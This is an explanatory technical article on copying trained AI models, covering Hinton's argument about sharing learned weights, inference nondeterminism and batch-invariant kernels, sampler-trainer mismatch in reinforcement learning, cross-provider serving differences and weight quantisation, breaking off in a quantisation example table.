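# Copying Trained AI Models and Sharing What Their Copies Learn

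## What a copy of a model is, and Hinton's argument about sharing

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run as many copies at once as they have machines for. People cannot copy their skills this way, so a student who wants to learn a surgeon's skill must train for years, however willing the surgeon is to explain it.

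Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, argues from this difference that copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned far faster than people can through language. He thinks digital intelligence may overtake biological intelligence partly for this reason. Most steps of the argument are plainly true, but how widely it applies depends on engineering details it leaves out: what a copy contains, how alike two copies behave, when what one copy learns can be added to another, and how much more a thousand copies achieve than one.

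### What training produces

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, by which the program multiplies any number passing along it. On StarTalk (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Hinton gave the example of a network that decides whether a photograph shows a bird. Units in the first layer respond to short edges between light and dark. Some units in the second layer respond to edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak, and others to edges that form a rough circle, which might be an eye. A unit in the third layer responds when a beak and an eye are in the right positions to make a head, and the final "bird" unit combines evidence from heads, feet and wingtips. Nobody could choose a billion weights by hand, so a training program has to find them.

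The program starts from random weights, the initialisation, with which the network's output for "bird" is about as strong as its output for "cat" or "politician". It then compares the output with the right answer and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how a small change in that weight would change the error. One could find those numbers by nudging each weight in turn and watching the result, but with a billion weights that means a billion trials for each small improvement. Backpropagation, the method that Hinton helped to establish in the 1980s, uses calculus to work backwards from the output through the layers and obtains the whole list at once. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

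w_new = w_old − η · g

Here g is the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program usually averages the gradient over a batch, a group of examples it processes together, and repeats the step many times. For a language model, the "right answer" is the next word, or piece of a word, in a text somebody has written.

Programmers write the code that changes the weights, not the weights themselves. Hinton says of the result, "It's a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work." A checkpoint is a file that saves these numbers at one moment of training. Developers often fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training it further on narrower data. All the models that descend from the same starting weights form a lineage.

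Lineage matters because a feature's position in the network depends on the random starting weights. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights may both end up with a beak detector, one at unit 12 and the other at unit 4,075. They can be equally good at finding birds, but weight number 8,000,000 will have a quite different function in each. Averaging the two files number by number would mix a beak detector with whatever is in the same place in the other network.

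### What a running copy consists of

An instance is one running process that uses a set of weights. When a user sends a question to a chatbot, software converts the text into numbers, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text the instance is working from is its context. In a late 2024 interview, Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said such networks have just two timescales. The activity of the units changes with every new sentence, while the weights, which hold the knowledge, change very slowly. In most chatbots, the weights do not change at all during a conversation.

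An instance therefore has several parts besides its weights, and a copy of the checkpoint leaves most of them behind.

| Part | What it is | Does copying the checkpoint preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | Yes, to the last bit, unless someone shrinks the file by storing fewer bits per weight |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of past gradients, which the training program uses to size its next steps | Only in a full training checkpoint; files meant for users normally omit it |
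| Context | The conversation, instructions and documents in front of the instance | No, but it is ordinary data and anyone with access can copy it separately |
| KV cache | Internal values ("keys" and "values") that a language model computes from the context and keeps to avoid repeating the work | No, but an instance with the same weights can recompute it from the context |
| Memory files | Notes and past conversations that the service saves and later puts back into the context | No; these are separate files |
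| Random seed | The number that starts the random choice among likely next words | No; the operator has to record it |
| Surrounding software | The network's layout, the text converter, hidden instructions, tools and settings | In part: the layout and converter usually travel with the weights, and the rest stays with the operator |
| Hardware | The chips that do the arithmetic | No; other chips will serve, though they may round numbers differently |

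The optimiser state is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect a model's answers. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. Stored at 32 bits each, these averages take up four times as much space as 16-bit weights. A developer who resumes training without them starts with the same weights but updates them somewhat differently.

The context and the memory files matter more to what a copy "knows". Suppose an instance has spent a day with an engineer on a fault in a factory's control software and has found the cause. The finding is in that instance's context, and perhaps in a note the service has saved. A fresh instance from the same checkpoint has the same general skills but no information about the factory. If someone gives it the notes, it can use only as much of the finding as they contain. A critical essay on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은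 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), traces a common misunderstanding to this arrangement. Because the service stores the earlier conversation and attaches it to the next question, users believe that a chatbot learns as they talk to it, although its weights don't change.

### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton set out his argument, which begins with the hardware, in a May 2023 lecture at Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He later gave a fuller abstract in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and he used the same title for the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024).

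Engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This takes extra electricity and very precise manufacture, because every chip must treat a one as a one and a zero as a zero despite its small physical flaws. It also makes the software separate from the machine, so the same weights give the same model on another computer, and the model can outlast any computer that runs it. Hinton calls such computation "immortal". On StarTalk he explained that if you save the weights on a tape, destroy all the hardware, and later build new hardware that runs the same instructions, the model "comes back to life".

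A computer that learns does not strictly need this separation, because nobody has to tell it each step. One could build it from cheap, low-power analog parts, in which physical quantities such as voltages and currents directly represent the numbers, and let it learn to use the peculiarities of its own parts. Its weights would then be useless to any other machine, because a weight that gives the right result in one circuit gives a slightly or badly wrong one in a circuit whose parts differ. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge ends with the hardware. Other researchers have adopted the term. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper on a learning method that might suit such chips, defines mortal computation as computation in systems whose software and hardware are no longer clearly separate.

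The brain is Hinton's chief example of a mortal computer. It runs on about 30 watts, a figure that came up in his 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, and it needs no factory. But the strengths of its connections suit only its own neurons. A computer is mortal in this sense if its knowledge can't leave the machine in the form in which the machine holds it. The term has nothing to do with how easily someone could switch the system off, and a digital model isn't mortal even though it is gone for good once its owner deletes every copy of the file.

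When what a model has learned can't be copied directly, the remaining way to pass it on is imitation. A younger analog computer can adjust itself until its outputs match those of an older one. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Developers also use it with digital models, for instance to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. Distillation works across different hardware and between unrelated models, since the student needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. The process is slow because each output reveals only a little about the teacher's weights, so the student needs a great many of them. Hinton compares it to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

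In Hinton's account, mortal hardware also has a handicap in learning, because it can't use backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards through the calculation that produced an output, so it needs an accurate model of that calculation, and a circuit with unknown quirks doesn't have one as a digital computer does. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, so digital systems would have an advantage over brains even if their copies never shared anything.

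### Pooling by averaging

The sharing argument starts from several copies with identical weights. Each copy processes different data, and for each the training program works out how its weights should change. The copies exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average. With K copies, starting weights w, and a proposed change Δ from each copy, the new weights are

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

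Say a weight is 0.500 in both copies, and training on the first copy's data would change it by +0.004, while training on the second's would change it by −0.001. The average change is +0.0015, so the weight becomes 0.5015 in both. The copies are then identical again and can repeat the exchange any number of times. The method depends on the copies starting with the same weights, because the first copy's change is useful to the second only if the weight has the same function in both.

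Hinton has made this point many times, with small variations. In 2023 he told On the Media about 10,000 copies on 10,000 computers, and accepted the interviewer's suggestion that it is as if the computers were telepathic. Speaking to Valence, he proposed imagining a thousand people who each take a different course and all end up knowing what every one of them learned. He made the point again in 2026, in a public lecture in Hobart in January and later on the Big Technology Podcast, where he called the averaging "very democratic" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*).

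The comparison with the thousand students slightly overstates how well copies share what they learn. Averaging the copies' changes shrinks any change that only one copy contributes. If one copy among 10,000 meets a rare fact, and the other copies' data don't affect the relevant weights, the average keeps one ten-thousandth of the change that would have stored the fact. Adding the changes instead would preserve it in full, but would overshoot wherever the copies had all learned the same thing. Training programs deal with this by tuning the learning rate and repeating the exchange very often, so that useful changes accumulate. A fact that occurs once in one copy's data may still barely change the shared weights.

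Hinton argues that this kind of sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. On StarTalk, he added that a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and lives for 2 or 3 billion seconds, while a large language model has about a trillion connections, around 1% as many, but thousands of times more experience. These figures support the claim that the models have processed more than a person could. Sharing speeds up the learning. A single computer could in principle work through the same text alone, batch after batch, and arrive at much the same weights, but it would need thousands of times as long. A person can't save that time by dividing the reading among other brains.

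### How many bits pass between copies

Hinton likes to express the advantage as a ratio. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of the Hobart lecture, he said that a person transfers roughly 100 bits to another by speaking a sentence, while two digital agents can share a billion bits by averaging their weights, which is ten million times as much. Notes on one of his lectures, titled *Hinton*, also give 100 bits for the sentence, but trillions of bits for each exchange between models. On the podcast he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits".

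The last figure allows one bit per connection. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and then the sum for a trillion weights is

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 terabytes

At 100 bits a sentence, the 2 terabytes equal 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleep, would need about 25,000 years to say them. A network link of 400 gigabits per second, a speed found inside modern data centres, would carry the same data in 40 seconds.

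These ratios describe how much data moves. They are not rates of learning, partly because the two sides of the comparison use different measures. A hundred bits is a fair estimate of the *information* in a sentence, meaning what remains after discounting everything a reader could have guessed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a sentence of a hundred letters carries about a hundred bits. Stored as plain text, the same sentence takes 800 bits. The 2 terabytes are a storage figure, with no discount for what the receiver already has.

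A large transfer can give the receiver almost no new information. If an operator sends a trillion weights to a machine that already holds the same file, 2 terabytes move and the receiver gains nothing. Or suppose one of two identical copies trains on a new sentence. The resulting gradient has a trillion entries, so sending it to the second copy moves terabytes. But the first machine could have sent the sentence itself, about 100 bits, and the second, running the same program on the same weights, would have computed practically the same gradient. Sending the gradient saves the second machine that calculation, but the gradient contains no more information about the world than the sentence does.

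Sharing what one copy learned from a single sentence saves the others little work. The saving becomes enormous when 10,000 copies each work through a different ten-thousandth of a library, because every copy gets what was learned from the whole library by processing only its own share and communicating with the others. Hinton's advantage is therefore better understood as a way to divide up the work of learning, in which high bandwidth lets copies exchange what they have learned instead of raw text.

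The size of the message is also a poor measure of how informative the training feedback was. Hinton made a related point on StarTalk, according to The Singju Post's transcript, by comparing supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the network is given the right answer, "bird", out of perhaps a thousand categories. In reinforcement learning, it makes a guess and is told only whether the guess was right, which Hinton called "much less information". If all the categories are equally likely, the right answer provides about 10 bits and the feedback on a guess at most 1, but the gradient has one number per weight in both cases.

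### Three claims in one argument

Hinton's argument joins three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stood.

The first is that copies are exact. This is true of the file, as a checksum can confirm, but not always of the model's behaviour. The OhmyNews essay objects that only stored data is identical to the last bit, since parallel chips carrying out trillions of operations often give slightly different results from one run or machine to the next. The objection is sound, but it weakens the case for sharing only slightly. Averaging requires each weight to have the same function in every copy, and small rounding differences don't change that. They matter more to someone who has to reproduce or audit a particular answer.

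The second claim is that copies can pool what they learn separately. This is well supported when identical copies average their changes after every step, because developers train large models this way. It is much less certain for copies that have trained separately for weeks. The same essay raises the case where the data on one server would lower a weight and the data on another would raise it. Such conflicts are ordinary, since two photographs in a single batch can produce one, and averaging resolves them. Averaging becomes a problem when both copies' weights have already changed a lot, because each copy has then computed its changes for weights that the other no longer has. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases has no learning of this kind to pool. The essay quotes Hinton as saying that copies can share what they know "instantly", which would require a service that continually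 turns conversations into weight changes and sends the result to every running copy.

The third claim is that pooling what copies learn makes intelligence scale. In his abstract, Hinton moves from the belief that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at *acquiring knowledge* to the belief that they may soon be much more intelligent than people. The second belief does not follow from the first alone. Hinton told Valence that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person but was "a not very good expert at everything". He also said on StarTalk that returns diminish when the data run out, and that Go programs trained to mimic expert moves could never get much better than the experts. They improved further only by playing against themselves, which produced new data. Copies could produce a great deal of new data in any field where a computer can generate the experience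 and check the outcome. But Hinton also thinks that people still learn better than these models from limited data, and in a field where each new observation takes a laboratory several months, 10,000 copies would have very little data to divide among themselves.

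## One model answering the same request a thousand times

Two copies of a checkpoint with the same checksum have identical weights. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple test of whether identical weights give identical answers to the same question when the operator turns off the random choice among likely next words. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba with publicly downloadable weights. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

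The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs produced at most 8 of the 80 answers, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 different answers.

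### How rounding turns into a different word

Computers do most of a neural network's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate scale, as in 1.23 × 10³. The chip rounds away whatever doesn't fit. In a format with three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. What each addition loses depends on the numbers it combines, so the order of a long sum affects the result. The article gives an extreme example:

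(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any digit that the computer keeps of 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token. The order of each sum depends on how the software divides the work among the many cores of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If the row arrives alone, the software splits it to keep both cores busy, and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each core works on whole rows and adds each one from left to right,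 ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to exactly 1,012, and each result is again rounded to three significant digits. The split sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The left-to-right sum stays at 1,000 because each added 4 is rounded away.

The number of rows depends on how many requests the server is handling. The server processes many users' requests in one batch because this uses the chip much more efficiently, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The same question therefore runs in a small batch at a quiet moment and in a large one at a busy moment. Other users' requests change the size and shape of the batch, and with it the order in which numbers are added, but none of their text gets into the answer.

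The resulting differences are usually tiny and rarely change which token is most probable. They matter when two candidates are almost tied, as "Queens" and "New" presumably were. Once the runs differ by one token, each continues from a different context, so the model is in effect answering two different requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second, with 512 tokens for each answer. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

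### Why random timing is not the cause

Before the article appeared, engineers often gave another explanation, which was that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of the sums varies too. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the article under the same title, wrote that he had believed this too, "like many others".

Some GPU operations add numbers in an order that changes at random from run to run. In an atomic add, for example, every core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But programmers have found ways to avoid atomic adds with little loss of performance, and a typical language model uses none when calculating the next token from its context. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. When its researchers multiplied one row by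 a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this with separate measurements. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the chip model, the software, the number format and the way the model was split across chips stayed the same. The exceptions came from operations with atomic adds, which the paper describes as rare in current software. Changing the batch size also changed the results.

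A server is thus deterministic in the sense that it would give exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests with the same timing. A single user can't arrange that, so the variation looks random to them. Knowing the correct cause also makes the problem easier to solve, because programmers can control the order of a sum much more easily than the moment when a core finishes.

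### Fixing the order, and what it costs

An operation is batch-invariant if its result for one request is the same to the last bit whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in a language model that involve long sums to be batch-invariant. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a common size, one core always handles a whole row, even if that leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the software divides the work the same way for every batch size, which reduced that operation's speed by about 20%.

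Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder. Its sums run over the stored keys and values for the whole context, and a single core would take too long when the context is long, so the software splits the sums into pieces for several cores. Standard software chooses the number of pieces based on the load, for example splitting a context of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits a 1,000-token context into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

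With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The researchers timed the method on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU. Standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with faster attention took 42.

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method as an option that is off by default. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta in 2026. The feature supports chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the developers have checked it on a list of models that includes DeepSeek-V3, several Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Users should probably stay close to that list. *Batch-invariance*, a student project by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), tried vLLM's first version on several small models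 outside the developers' original test and found that none of them was batch-invariant.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports how many different outputs SGLang produced in 50 trials. When prompts of different lengths from one long text shared a batch, normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for a single prompt, while deterministic mode always gave one. Deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, because SGLang derives its random choices from a seed attached to the request, so the same request with the same seed gives the same text.

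Researchers have since looked for ways to get the same guarantee without giving up the fastest kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip). Zhao and colleagues observed that most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. They therefore process each prompt alone and then pad the batch to a constant size with dummy entries. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the shape of the batch fixed. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their program chooses the kernels in advance to suit the expected traffic.

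| Method | Who measured it, and on what | Cost against normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab; 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 62% to 112% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS; 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes | Xin and colleagues; 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
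| vLLM's mode | *BlockLock*; 8- and 14-billion-parameter models | More than twice the time |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock*; the same models | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| Kernels chosen in advance | Xin and colleagues; the same 30- and 70-billion-parameter models | 4% to 17% more time per token |

The very high figures need some care because they come from teams that were presenting a faster alternative, and the worst of them arose when the slower mode couldn't keep up with incoming requests and a queue built up. Even so, the standard modes slow a busy server considerably. Gond and colleagues found that one user's request for a reproducible answer can slow down everyone else. With ten ordinary requests, their server produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a reproducible answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch in deterministic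 mode, and output fell to 415. Their own system generates all text normally. Only for users who have asked for reproducibility, it then rechecks the text in fixed-size blocks and redoes the part after any mismatch.

A developer with its own software may incur much less overhead. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels that the company built into both training and inference, with overhead it calls minimal.

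All of these methods work only if the setup stays the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch invariance alone doesn't keep answers the same when an operator divides the model among a different number of GPUs. Switching to another type of chip can also change the answers.

### Different text, similar ability

The number of requests a model handles at once affects the wording of its answers much more than their quality. Xin and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,319 school-level maths problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. With standard software, the text of the solution changed on 790 problems (about 60%), but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer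 on 16.

A user who asks a maths problem has about the same chance of a correct answer whichever copy of the model replies. This may not hold for every kind of task. A small change early in a long piece of reasoning can affect more of the steps that follow, and on a test with few questions, the effects of rounding can look like a difference in skill. Engineers who compare models that score within about a percentage point of each other therefore have good reason to want reproducible runs.

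### When one copy writes and another learns

Small numerical differences can seriously disrupt reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes attempts at a task, and the training program raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowers the probability of those in attempts that scored badly. Developers usually divide the work between two copies with the same weights. One copy, the sampler, generates the attempts in software designed for fast text generation. The other, the trainer, recomputes each token's probability and computes the gradient in different software. Because the two programs use different kernels and batches, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

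*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the sampler wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At the word "that", the trainer, with the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

The usual training formula assumes that the attempts came from the very model it is changing. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several types of data, training often collapsed because of a few tokens or even one. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and only 0.01 in the trainer, while the others in the same text differed by around 0.001. The trainer then meets a token in 40 of 100 attempts that it would itself have written in one, and learns from it 40 times too often. The standard remedy, importance weighting, multiplies the token's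 contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = p_trainer / p_sampler = 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025

Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on maths problems. The first had no correction for the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, and its reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the gap suddenly jumped. The second used importance weighting to correct for the gap and trained smoothly, though a small gap remained. The third used batch-invariant kernels to make the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit, and it also trained smoothly.

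Other groups have since found the same pattern. The *Diagnosing* paper compares two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in the mismatch. After step 280, reward on the training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in the run with the mismatch, while the run whose two copies computed bit-identical results kept improving and reached 0.753. The researchers also checked whether each update moved the sampler's probabilities in the intended direction. In a short test with a smaller model, 17.3% of them moved the wrong way, while none did when the two copies computed identically. The optimiser had partly been adjusting the weights to quirks of the trainer's arithmetic, which did not help the sampler.

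Researchers disagree about whether the sampler and trainer must match exactly. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, aligned the two for a 35-billion-parameter model, which took 25% more time, and saw no meaningful gain in reward. But that run lasted only 50 steps, and several of the collapses elsewhere came after about 300. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the instability as an optimisation problem that developers can solve with a suitable learning-rate schedule. This is compatible with the experiments above, because a mismatch could start the instability while smaller updates keep it from growing.

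The two copies can disagree even when their arithmetic matches. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that large training systems often let the sampler keep writing while the trainer updates, so the sampler may be using outdated weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this lag from the numerical gap. It finds that the gap stays roughly constant during training, while the lag comes from the trainer's own updates and can feed back into later ones.

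### Which sameness Hinton's argument needs

In an abstract for the 2023 machine-learning conference ICML, Hinton wrote that the main advantage of digital intelligence is the ability to run "many copies of exactly the same model" on different hardware. "Exactly the same" could refer to the weights, the computation or the behaviour. Two copies have identical weights if their files match bit for bit. Their computation is identical if the chips also carry out the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, so that the same context always gives the same probabilities. Their behaviour is identical if they write the same text, which requires the same context and, at temperatures above zero, the same random choices. The 1,000 Feynman runs had identical weights, but differences in computation led to 80 different answers.

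Hinton's averaging requires the copies to have identical weights, but their computations don't have to match exactly. Two copies produce different weight changes anyway because they have seen different data, and rounding normally adds very little to that difference. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because, when some copies gather the experience and another learns from it, the developer has to make their arithmetic agree or control the effects of the mismatch.

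If 1,000 copies all write the same attempt at a maths problem, the trainer learns no more than it would from one. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, which documents the program's reproducible mode, therefore tells users who train models on many attempts at the same problem to give each request a different seed, so that the attempts differ but anyone can reproduce each one.

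## The same model on different chips and at lower precision

All 1,000 runs about Feynman used the same software and the same weights. But a company that serves millions of people often has to use several kinds of chip to get enough capacity, and many users want to run a model on a laptop that couldn't hold the full file. Moving a model to another digital chip changes only the software and the arithmetic, not the weights. Storing the weights with fewer bits changes them in the same way for every copy, while an analog chip changes them differently in each copy.

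### Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each type of chip needs its own optimised software, and the company aims to give users the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, some users got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three overlapping faults, none of which affected the models' weights.

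The earliest was a routing error unrelated to differences between chips. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context of one million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Tests before release were unlikely to catch a fault that depended on the distribution of live traffic, and Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the live service.

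On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected. Afterwards, it added a test for out-of-place characters to its deployment process.

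The remaining fault came from the way the TPUs' software handled precision. To choose the next token, the software ranks the candidates and drops the least likely ones. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips, so the chips have to exchange candidates to rank them. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the relevant part of a TPU works natively with 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the programmers' code into the chip's instructions, therefore converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the software dropped the most probable token from the list.

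A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.4012. The 16-bit format has no value between about 0.4004 and 0.4023, so it rounds the probability to 0.4004. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the best token fails the test.

Engineers had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. The software used a fast approximate method to find the top candidates, and on TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again did not say what share of requests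 was affected. The bug was very hard to catch in testing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude can often still reach a good final answer after an isolated mistake. The scores were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Once the engineers found the causes, they fixed the service by changing the routing and the code, without retraining a model.

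### One open model on fifteen services

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can offer the same model on their own machines. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compares such services with its own installation of the official weights. It gives each service 500 tasks that require the model to call software tools, 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. For each test it divides the service's score by the score of its own installation, and it then averages the three ratios. A service that scored 22% on the tool tasks, where the reference scored 37%, and matched the reference elsewhere would get

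(22/37 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 86%

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists late 2026 results for fifteen services running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, while Novita scored 93%, Cerebras 92%, Groq 90%, Together AI 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Unusual chips don't explain this ranking well. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova all designed their own chips, but SambaNova scored 99%, and Together AI, which mainly uses Nvidia's GPUs, scored second lowest.

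The explanations Artificial Analysis gave when it launched the index have little to do with arithmetic. Some services cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, or truncated long documents. Some misread the model's tool-call format. Others let the model reason less than the reference did at the same nominal setting. For two of the models, the weakest services produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

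*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported an earlier comparison in which most services scored 93.3% with gpt-oss-120b on a difficult mathematics test, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". After an update, Azure also scored 93.3%. A customer who saw only the first result might have concluded that Azure had a worse copy of the model.

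Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had similar trouble with other companies' services. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of third parties, and says that many odd benchmark scores came from wrong settings for the random choice of tokens. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests, including one with very long answers, because short answers may not reveal errors in the KV cache or losses from reduced precision. Tool calls are especially fragile. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, where its tool calling was "broken", although the model had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error on Moonshot's own service.

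Comparing tokens directly can reveal differences that test scores miss. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off, and checked about 500,000 output tokens from each against a 16-bit reference copy. The services differed substantially in how closely they matched the reference. The paper cautions that a poor match means a different setup, not necessarily a worse model.

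### From 16 bits to 4

The services may also differ because some of them quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 patterns and four bits only 16. Software therefore splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In a simple version, the scale is the largest weight in the block divided by 7. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the scale to approximate the original weight.

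Here the largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
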